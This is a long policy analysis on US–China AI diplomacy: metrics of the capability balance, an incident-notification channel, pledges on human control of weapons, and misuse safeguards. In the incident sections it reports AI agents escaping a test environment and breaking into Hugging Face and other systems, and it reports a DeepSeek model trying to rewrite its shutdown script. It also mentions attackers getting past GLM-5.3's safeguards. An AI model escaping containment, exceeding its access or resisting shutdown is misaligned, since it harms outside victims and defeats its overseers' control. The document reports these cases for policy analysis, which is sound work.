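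The figures on adoption are weak. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's, but that figure measures spending more than use and leaves out Chinese state funding. The House committee found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. An American factory that runs a Chinese model adds to both American adoption and China's share of the model market, so it shifts the balance toward the United States on one metric and toward China on the other.

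### Military use

Military use of AI matters most to the fear of attack, but outsiders can see very little of it. In a report that appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), CNAS estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind the United States. Leading Chinese models scored about 50 to 56 percent on a demanding software test, 5 to 10 points below their American rivals. CNAS judged that these models could support intelligence analysis and help plan operations, but said that their energy needs and slow responses had kept the Chinese military from deploying them widely.

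These figures describe what models could do for an army, but not how much either army relies on them, which both governments keep secret. A country with a weaker model could gain more from AI if its officers trained with it and its weapons were built to use it. The line between civilian and military companies is also unclear. The House committee devoted an annex to Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

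### Worldwide use of open-weight models

China's position is strongest here. On OpenRouter and similar marketplaces, Chinese models sell for as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American ones, according to the CNAS report in Huxiu. Fudan University found that developers worldwide are increasingly building on Chinese open models, which could also spread the Chinese software and cloud services that support them. Williams (2026) argued in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States had bet on leading through frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

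Marketplace traffic and download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. A developer may download a model once and run it on thousands of machines, or download it and never use it. Wide use also does not give China control over the copies, which keep working without contact with the company that made them. The House committee still fears dependence on Chinese AI, which it compares with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment was cheap enough to spread through American networks and later cost billions of dollars to remove.

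### A rule on outside testing, metric by metric

Suppose both countries agree that companies may release a frontier model only after independent experts have tested it, which takes two months. Companies may train the model and use it internally in the meantime. Without the agreement, they could release it as soon as they finished it. The table shows the likely effect on each metric.

| Metric | Country favored | Reason |
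|---|---|---|
| Best released model | Neither | Both countries release two months later |
| Best model held | United States, slightly | American laboratories keep using their new models, while Chinese ones wait longer to distill from them |
| Computing power | Neither | The rule moves no chips |
| Capacity to run agents | United States | Only the developer can run a new model during the wait, and American developers have more chips |
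| Adoption | China, probably | Businesses that rely on cheaper models below the frontier do not have to wait |
| Military use | Neither, if both armed forces are exempt | Military systems do not have to wait for the civilian tests |
| Worldwide use of open-weight models | United States | Chinese companies depend more on open release, and their models may fail the tests |

The result for open-weight models depends on what the tests require. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, so a strict standard would be harder for an open model to meet. GLM-5.3 would probably have failed one. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, but the same techniques did not work against protected Claude models. If testers could only publish their findings, not block a release,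 the American advantage would shrink to the effect of a two-month delay.

The details of the rule could also change the result for released models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese company finishes an equal one in August. If both must wait two months for testing, they release in March and October, and the lag stays at seven months. If the definition of "frontier" covers only the American model, the releases come in March and August, and the lag falls to five months. If both are tested but the Chinese model fails and takes another three months to fix, it comes out the following January, and the lag rises to ten months.

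The definition of "deploy" matters just as much. If it included internal use, the rule would stop American laboratories from using their newest models for research, and most of their advantage in the second and fourth rows would disappear. The rule might then also slow progress at the frontier.

A shorter wait would reduce all of these effects. The British and American institutes published their cyber tests of Kimi K3 seven days after the model came out, before the planned release of its weights. They called the results preliminary, and testing for several kinds of danger would take longer, but it would not technically require two months.

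### How to choose

Negotiators can start with what each government says it fears losing. In May, Bessent called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance", and the House committee fears dependence on Chinese open-weight models. American support is therefore most likely to depend on how a measure affects the capability of each country's best models and the worldwide use of its models. Fudan University, which does not speak for the government, describes China's main concern as fair access to computing power, through supply chains that Washington can't cut or tamper with. Beijing is therefore likely to judge a measure first by its effect on chips.

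The parties then need a metric that both sides can observe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI development, and some of its criteria also apply to metrics. A good condition captures what the parties care about, and they can tell without dispute when it has been met. These aims often conflict. Military use is close to what governments care about but almost impossible to verify, while a chip count is easier to verify but less direct.

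Finke gave accuracy more weight than verification, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that were less afraid would put more weight on verification. Trump has refused strong regulation of AI, so the less fearful case seems closer to the present. That favors imperfect metrics that inspectors can check over more accurate ones that they can't.

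The metric must also be hard to game. Companies have money at stake and, as Finke notes, will work to satisfy a condition whatever its purpose. They can train on public tests to look stronger, or keep their best model private to look weaker. They can also rent chips through a foreign subsidiary so that the chips are left out of the national count. Private tests, such as PortBench, prevent companies from training on the questions but require a tester that both sides trust. CAISI would struggle to be that tester alone. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent institute, NIST, published a statement in which the US commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates".

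Most measures are best judged by two metrics, each with its own tolerance. As the first metric, chip use, including rented chips, suits agreements about hardware, and private tests of released models suit agreements about models if testers from both countries run them. The second metric should cover the area where the measure is most likely to do damage that the first would miss. For the testing rule, that is the worldwide use of open-weight models, because the rule could leave the seven-month lag unchanged while China lost much of its foreign market. Agent capacity, adoption and military use are too hard to verify to serve as treaty limits, but each government will estimate them privately before it signs.

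## Incident notification and human control of weapons

Supporters of incident notification and of pledges to keep humans in charge of weapons usually call both balance-neutral. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the incident channel agreed in September 2026 would neither restrain AI innovation nor change the balance of AI power. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. Unlike arms control, it has no means of verification or enforcement.

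A warning about an AI accident also reveals information about the sender's AI, and a promise to keep humans involved in weapons decisions can limit one military more than the other. Both effects depend on details that the US and Chinese governments have mostly not published.

### What the governments have said about the channel

At talks in New York on September 20, the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had excluded chip export controls from the discussion. This made the proposal easier to judge on its own, because neither side could trade it for a concession on chips.

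Both governments confirmed the channel six days later, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". Bessent has since spoken of serious incidents involving the sender's own models, but EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what the receiver should do after an alert.

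China has published less about the design of an emergency channel. In late August, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV called for the two countries to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) treats that distinction as the starting point for any serious talks. It recommends that the two governments define such threats so that they can decide when to slow AI development. The distinction could also keep complaints about copied models and chip controls out of the emergency channel.

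### How a warning would work

Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest public design for a notification channel, though its recommendations are provisional. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a model that slowly gets worse. Karson and Koh would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state, though in the first hours of a cyberattack nobody may know whether a state is responsible.

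The company that runs the model will often detect the problem first. Its staff have to recognize that it is serious and tell their own government before that government can tell anyone else. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for such reports. They would set up the channel anyway, because waiting for a mature system could take too long.

The notice would give technical facts, such as what happened, which systems it affected and whether it was continuing, without assigning blame or sharing intelligence. Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department send and receive notices with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing center. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Technical staff in both countries could then discuss an alert without first referring it to their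 political superiors.

Existing US–China hotlines are too slow and too political for incident notification. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Karson and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. They prefer channels with civilian hosts and regular non-emergency exchanges, so that officials already know one another when a crisis comes.

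A government that receives a notice can warn companies, disconnect exposed systems and look for signs of the same intrusion. It can also delay retaliation while it asks questions. But it usually can't confirm that the notice is true. A state that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could blame a runaway model, and a suspicious receiver might mistake an honest notice for the same trick. A record of accurate notices would make later ones easier to believe, which is another reason for routine use.

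In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose shared definitions, notification procedures, routine exchanges and a joint review after each incident. The review would let the country that received the first notice compare it with what investigators later found.

### The July 2026 break-ins as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had broken into other organizations' systems. More is publicly known about the OpenAI case. During a test of cyber skills, several models escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

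The dates show how much a notice could have contained at each stage. The first comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the next two from Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*.

| Date | Event | Possible content of a notice |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and staff let the test continue | A warning sign, with no known victim |
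| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | A victim, but no public explanation of the source |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The source, and the fact that nobody ordered the attack |
| By July 31 | OpenAI has found more affected organizations | A correction to the list of victims |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two independent firms publish technical reports | A fuller account of the cause |

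The breach probably would not have triggered an emergency notice. It does not clearly meet Karson and Koh's definition, because it threatened no lives and the companies contained it without a large-scale public response. American officials could have argued either way about whether it was a "national security event". The breach would fit more easily into the routine exchanges.

A useful notice could have been limited to three facts: an American laboratory's AI agents had left a test without permission and entered an outside company's systems, no government had ordered this, and the investigation was continuing. It would not have needed the model's name, size or training method. Even so, Beijing would have learned from it that an American laboratory had agents able to break into a technology company on their own.

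OpenAI told the public more than that, saying the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported. A private notice with the same content on July 21 would have given China no advantage. If OpenAI had known enough to send one on July 16, Beijing would have learned of the unreleased model five days early. That might have encouraged Chinese laboratories to try harder, but it would not have given them the chips or methods to build an equal model. The effect is very small compared with a lag of four to nine months.

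A notice that described the software flaws would be more sensitive. Defenders need those details to protect their systems, but an intelligence agency could use them to attack unpatched ones. The two governments could limit early notices to protective steps and describe the flaws once the affected companies had fixed them.

The notice would probably have prevented little harm in July. Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the intrusion. The other victims that OpenAI identified were a Modal Labs customer and an account at an unnamed service. Chinese laboratories publish models on Hugging Face, so with the notice they could have checked their accounts and files a few days sooner.

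Prompt notice would have helped much more if the agents had entered a Chinese power company instead. Chinese officials would have seen a skilled attack from American servers. Tsinghua University's international security center, CISS, warns that rivals could easily mistake such an event for intentional escalation. If OpenAI had again taken five days to explain an intrusion it knew about, Beijing would have had to decide during those days whether to respond. Prompt notice could have prevented retaliation for an attack that nobody had ordered.

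A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have removed the delay inside OpenAI, whose staff had seen a warning in June and judged that the test could continue. A domestic duty to report such warnings might have helped more.

The first notice would also have listed too few victims. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) says that OpenAI later found more affected organizations than it had first reported. A foreign government that discovered an unlisted victim on its own might suspect a cover-up. Senders should therefore label early notices as provisional and promise updates.

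A two-country channel would also miss some victims. In June, an OpenAI model entered an Australian portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, so the Australian government needed a warning. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients.

### Whether regular notices would favor one side

A single notice reveals little, but regular use of the channel could gradually teach one government more about the other's laboratories. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials count insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities as a benefit of AI safety talks. Beijing could learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

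The United States might send more notices, because its companies have stronger unreleased models and so more ways to have a serious accident. But American companies sometimes publicly disclose their accidents anyway, as they did in July. If Chinese companies disclose fewer, each Chinese notice would give the United States more new information. These effects work in opposite directions, and neither seems large enough to change any of the usual metrics much.

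Because the channel is voluntary, a government could also stay silent if it feared revealing too much. That keeps the measure close to neutral but makes it less useful for safety, since the most alarming incidents may involve the models a government most wants to hide.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they struggled to communicate quickly. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to send messages by telegraph runner. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, gives the slow communication as a reason for the interest in a direct line. The two countries set up their hotline in 1963, then agreed in the early 1970s on rules for using it and for avoiding accidents.

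| | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | An unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on missile warning systems; interference with those systems | Dangerous encounters between the two navies and their aircraft on or over the high seas |
| Main duties | Notify the other side at once if the event could start a nuclear war; try to make one's own weapon harmless; announce test launches toward the other country | Avoid collisions; stay out of the other navy's formations; do not simulate attacks; use agreed signals |
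| Means of contact | The hotline, for urgent messages | Naval attachés and annual meetings |
| Limit on the size of forces | None | None |

Neither agreement reduced the number of missiles or ships either country had, so both were neutral by that measure. They did restrict behavior, because captains in both navies could no longer use near-collisions to harass the other side.

Useful figures exist only for the naval agreement. By most American counts, dangerous encounters fell by roughly 60 percent, from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. The agreement was not the only cause, since relations improved in the early 1970s and earlier collisions had frightened both navies. The count also depends on what American officers considered dangerous.

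Two facts support giving the agreement a good part of the credit. The Soviet navy spent much more time on the open ocean in the 1970s than in the 1960s, which gave ships more chances to meet. The figure was also low in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, so better relations can't explain it. Officers also met every year to review specific encounters and complain about individual captains. The rules did less to stop deliberate acts. In 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over territorial waters.

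There is no similar count for the 1971 agreement, because the events it covers are rare and often secret. A false alarm in 1979 showed one weakness in the agreement, which required notification only if an event could create a risk of nuclear war and let each government judge that for itself. A training program loaded by mistake had made American computers display a Soviet missile attack, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, soon complained to President Jimmy Carter about the danger.

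The US–China channel is closer to the 1971 agreement, since it provides for warnings but sets no rules of conduct. Godek and Elmgren would add regular meetings modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Meetings alone do not always prevent incidents either. The collision near Hainan happened three years after that agreement began.

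### The nuclear and military pledges

Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons grew out of five years of unofficial talks between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and the Tsinghua center, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*.

If both countries would have kept human control anyway, the pledge changes neither one's capability, so its effect on the gap is zero under the test for shifts in the balance. There are good reasons to think both would have. A machine with authority to launch would take the most important decision in government away from the leaders who signed the pledge, and it might act on a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was an error, and an automatic system that acted on the warning could have started a war.

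For the same reason, the pledge may remove only a small risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. The pledge also does not prevent a more plausible danger, which is that a president with full control of the decision could order a launch after an AI system misreads the warning data.

The nuclear pledge would start to constrain a government if it came to fear that a first strike could kill its leaders or cut their links to the missiles, because automatic retaliation would then look more attractive. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it has more reason for that fear and might give up more by keeping the pledge. Missiles on submarines and mobile launchers reduce the problem, because enough of them could survive for leaders to wait before retaliating.

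The November 2026 understanding is harder to sort. In the interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent described it in two ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). He also said, much more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

| Version | What it would forbid | Likely effect on the balance |
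|---|---|---|
| A human must be involved in launching a major operation | An AI system starting a war by itself | Neutral, since neither government is known to want this |
| A human must be involved in every military decision that uses AI | Fully automatic missile defense, or drones that choose targets after losing contact | Binding if one military depends more on such systems |

An invented example shows how the broad version could favor one side even if both countries accept identical terms. Suppose a human needs 20 seconds to approve each shot at an incoming missile, while an automatic system needs 2 seconds. In one minute, a defense with human approval can shoot at 3 missiles and an automatic one at 30. If China could fire 20 missiles at an American base in that minute and the United States could fire only 3 at a Chinese one, the rule would leave 17 missiles unopposed at the American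 base and none at the Chinese base.

Cheating could have the same effect between equal forces. If each side faced 20 missiles and only the United States obeyed the rule, American defenders could shoot at 3 and Chinese defenders at all 20. The narrow version avoids most of this problem because a commander who approved the start of an operation could leave every later shot to machines. For the same reason, it does little to slow an escalating battle.

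### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth making

Critics can fairly object that nobody can check these promises. Counting missiles doesn't show an inspector how the software that controls them works, and neither military would show that software to its rival. A system that requires human approval in peacetime might have a setting that skips it in war. Even an honest military could meet the wording of the pledge while an exhausted officer approves every recommendation within seconds, without reviewing it.

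Some promises don't need checking because neither side gains by breaking them. The table uses invented numbers to show how state A values each combination of choices, with higher numbers better. State B has the same preferences.

| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 4 | 1 |
| **A automates** | 3 | 2 |

A does best by copying B. If A expects B to keep human approval, keeping it is worth 4 to A and automating only 3, because automation adds a risk of accidents. If A expects B to automate, A will do the same to avoid falling behind. The danger is that one side automates because it wrongly expects the other to, and even an unverifiable pledge can make that mistake less likely. Each government can also write the pledge into its military doctrine and its requirements for new weapons.

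If A gained 5 instead of 3 by automating while B kept human approval, A would automate regardless of what it expected B to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise without inspection would not hold. The reply to the critics therefore depends on how valuable speed is. It is convincing for nuclear launch decisions, where surviving forces let leaders wait and an accident would be ruinous, but much weaker for missile defense and drone warfare, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives.

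Governments could make compliance with the November understanding somewhat easier to judge without opening their software to inspection. They could publish a shared definition of a "major" operation, say who must approve one, and exchange the written rules their officers follow. Either side could still break these rules in secret, but a published order that contradicted them would be an obvious breach.

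## Safeguards against misuse by third parties

Terrorists and criminals could use AI to harm either country, and Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from them has support in China. Xiao reports that in July the chair of the World AI Conference in Shanghai called for closer cooperation against such misuse. Xiao considers preventing such misuse perhaps the most promising subject for early cooperation, and suggests that the two governments identify critical infrastructure to protect and cyber activities that both would rule out.

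Misuse safeguards, which stop people from using AI to cause serious harm, can be close to neutral between the US and China because states rarely need what they block. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis in which cutting off information and materials can stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state program, which other states have to deter. Governments have their own laboratories and specialists, so neither country loses much when an amateur can't get help from a chatbot.

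Some safeguards also affect people who are not attackers. Several restrict what Chinese developers can learn from American models or how they can distribute their own.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who pays | Country favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Purchases of genetic material for a dangerous pathogen | DNA makers and their customers | Neither |
| Filters on model outputs | Dangerous answers from a model that its developer hosts | Developers, and users with harmless questions that the filter refuses | Neither, if the rule covers only hosted models |
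| Customer checks | Use of hosted models under false or suspect identities | Developers and customers | United States, if the checks exclude people by country |
| Protection of weights | Theft of a complete model | Developers | United States |
| Limits on distillation | Copying a model's skills from its answers | American developers, and Chinese developers who lose training material | United States |
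| Limits on open-weight release | Unrestricted use of a downloaded model | Mostly Chinese developers, and their users everywhere | United States |

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy the DNA. The company that makes it can compare the order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens, ask what the customer wants it for, and refuse the sale. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center propose requiring US companies to screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), verify each customer, and report any who fail verification.

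The companies pay for software and staff, and their customers face higher prices or longer waits. No chips, models or training methods change hands, so the measure has almost no effect on any metric of the capability balance. If only one country screened orders, it could lose some business to the other, because customers in a hurry would order there. An attacker could also order there. Each country's protection therefore depends on the other's rules, which gives both governments a reason to want an agreement.

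Reports of refused orders could reveal something about a country's research. Each government could keep its own reports and share only warnings about suspicious buyers.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that list-based screening will probably miss future AI-designed sequences, which may not resemble anything on the list. The companies would then need tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. Sharing such tools would transfer a little biological AI but would hardly help either country build a stronger general model.

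### Filters and customer checks

A filter is a separate program that reads a user's questions and the model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer pays to run it and may lose customers whose harmless questions it blocks. The developer's staff can switch it off for their own work, so a filter does not reduce the capability of a country's best model.

In November 2026 the safety organization Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's safeguards. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the safeguards and 12 percent with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test concerned loss of control, not misuse, but it shows how much a model's behavior can depend on software that stays on the provider's servers, which people who download the model don't get. A rule requiring a filter on every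 hosted model would therefore treat the two countries alike, but a rule requiring safeguards to work however people run the model would in effect limit open weights.

Developers use customer checks to control who may use a hosted model. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos with selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with filters for sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. By mid-July officials had lifted the order for Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

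These restrictions excluded Chinese hospitals and power companies as well as criminals. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) grant that Chinese institutions could use such models to defend themselves. But they would keep access out of the talks because any offer of it is now "politically radioactive" in the United States, as the analyst Paul Triolo put it. China still gets some of the benefit, because when American defenders find a flaw in software that both countries use, the repair protects Chinese users too.

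Even an identity check that ignored nationality would not be quite neutral. American AI companies don't officially serve users in China, but many Chinese researchers reach their models through intermediaries abroad (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). A company that blocked every false identity would cut off those researchers along with the criminals.

### Protecting weights from theft

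A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without its filters or customer checks, so those safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. The developer bears the burden of that security, mostly through tighter limits on staff access and slower work.

The leader benefits more from protection against theft because it has more worth stealing. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a Chinese laboratory that stole the best American model could close that gap at once, though it would still need enough chips to run the model. An American laboratory that stole the best Chinese model would gain much less, and nothing if the weights were already public. China would therefore give up more than the United States under a mutual promise not to steal, if both countries kept it.

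Beijing also wants to protect Chinese models. In July, officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Developers can secure their model weights without an agreement, and many would. A treaty could add an exchange of security methods, but methods that keep criminals out of a Chinese laboratory might also keep American spies out. Both governments therefore have reason to share only basic methods.

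### Limiting distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 670 per account. It also called distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. A limit on use therefore has to distinguish copying by a rival from heavy ordinary use.

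Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Its report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, which helped make up for restricted access to chips.

Distillation is only indirectly connected to terrorism. An attacker has little reason to train a new model, but a Chinese laboratory could use distillation to copy a dangerous skill and then release it in an open model without the original's safeguards. A limit on distillation prevents misuse by keeping the skill from the Chinese laboratory, at least for a time. Because the limit works by holding back Chinese capability, negotiators can't design it to leave the US–China balance unchanged.

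American companies have acted without waiting for an agreement. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Honest customers lost that function too. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that by late November such measures and the new US rules on overseas data centers were delaying Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

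It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the limits on distillation. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), but that forecast is about chips, not distillation. The limits on distillation favor the United States in any case. They could add months to China's lag if Chinese progress depends on American models as heavily as the House Homeland Security Committee believes, but may add only weeks if distillation matters less.

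When Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies in the summer, China's Commerce Ministry called such proposals a double standard and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the US had not used distillation as grounds for putting any Chinese open-weight developer on its Entity List of restricted foreign companies.

### Limiting open-weight release

Developers can correct a hosted model after they discover a danger, but they can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but this did not remove the copies already in circulation.

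Leaving dangerous material out of the training data does not reliably prevent misuse. The developers of Evo, an AI model for biological design, removed data on harmful viruses, but CSIS reports that users could add such data back through further training.

Limits on open weights would hurt Chinese companies most, because they release almost all their leading models this way. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open release attracts attention, investors and talented staff, and puts Chinese technology into products around the world. It also helps companies that are short of chips, because customers who run a model on their own machines don't use the developer's chips. But Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that companies were still working out how to profit from open models, and that continued government support was not guaranteed.

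American users would also be worse off. Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Cursor all use Chinese models, according to MacCarthy, and these models account for more than a third of business use on the marketplace OpenRouter. Defenders also use them. Xiao notes that an open model from Z.ai helped contain the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July.

### Whether Washington should press for limits

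MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States should not use safety talks to press China to restrict open models. They write that Beijing would see this as "a backdoor way" to hold back its competitiveness. Such pressure would also contradict American policy, since the United States places no restrictions on open models at home and praised their "geostrategic value" in 2025.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular exchanges between technical experts about narrowly defined dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. Each government would show the other how it tests for and reduces these dangers, but neither would make its precautions conditional on the other's. The experts could also work together on making open models safer, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out a deal in which Washington would supply better chips in return for Beijing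 restricting open models.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further and produce AI safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, with modest constraints on American capabilities. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, supports the case for pressure by calling advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security and identifying at least seven Chinese developers that have released formidable systems with open weights. On the Chinese side, *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a China Daily opinion column by Li Yang, attributes the case for protecting closed models to commercial fear.

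MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about how Beijing would react. An American demand would fall mainly on Chinese companies, help their American competitors, and come from a government that already restricts their access to chips. But keeping the subject out of negotiations leaves a large gap in the safeguards. MacCarthy's own proposal, published the same day, shows how hard the subject is to avoid. Under it, independent auditors would test all models for dangers in biology, cyberattack and loss of control, and the US would bar websites and cloud companies from hosting foreign open models that had not passed. If no open model could pass, because users can remove its safeguards, the test would amount to a ban.

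Beijing has its own reasons to impose limits. In his July speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi called for openness and, separately, for security and control. Webster takes this to mean that China has not yet settled how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the government already watches its internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought regulation might soon change. At the time, the Chinese government was also considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models.

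### DeepSeek's own limits

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published rules for releasing its future models. It will give each model separate ratings for the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe three tiers.

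| Tier | Ability in the area of danger | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with "red lines" for unacceptable danger, steps to reduce the risk, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

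DeepSeek will turn off the filters that protect its hosted service when it tests each candidate for open release. It will also approve hosting and open release separately, so it could sell access to a model while keeping the weights private.

A model's tier depends on what other companies have released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 for cyberattack skill and the best closed model 80, in invented units. A DeepSeek model that scored 70 would be in L2. If Alibaba then released an open model that scored 75, the same DeepSeek model would fall into L1 and need only standard checks. This makes sense for one company, because withholding a weaker model would hardly hinder an attacker who could download a stronger one. But if every company followed the same rule, each release could loosen the requirements for the next. The red lines are meant to stop this, but they apply only from L2 upward.

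Outsiders will find the policy hard to check because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety analyses. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) reported for the Shanghai news outlet Yicai that the committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams, including management, safety, legal and product staff. These members may have to choose between a safety margin and a popular release.

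Still, because of the policy, a US–China agreement with the same rule would require DeepSeek to give up little that it had not already decided to give up. The agreement would be a new burden for Chinese competitors without such a policy, though mostly once their models reached the closed frontier.

### How much safeguards could reduce the risk of an epidemic

No AI-assisted epidemic has occurred, so estimates of what safeguards would achieve rest on judgment. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

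| Condition | Median expert forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3 percent a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.25 percent means one every 80 years. The unconditional forecast is close to a forecast that assumes no help from AI, because most of the experts did not expect these capabilities until 2030 or later.

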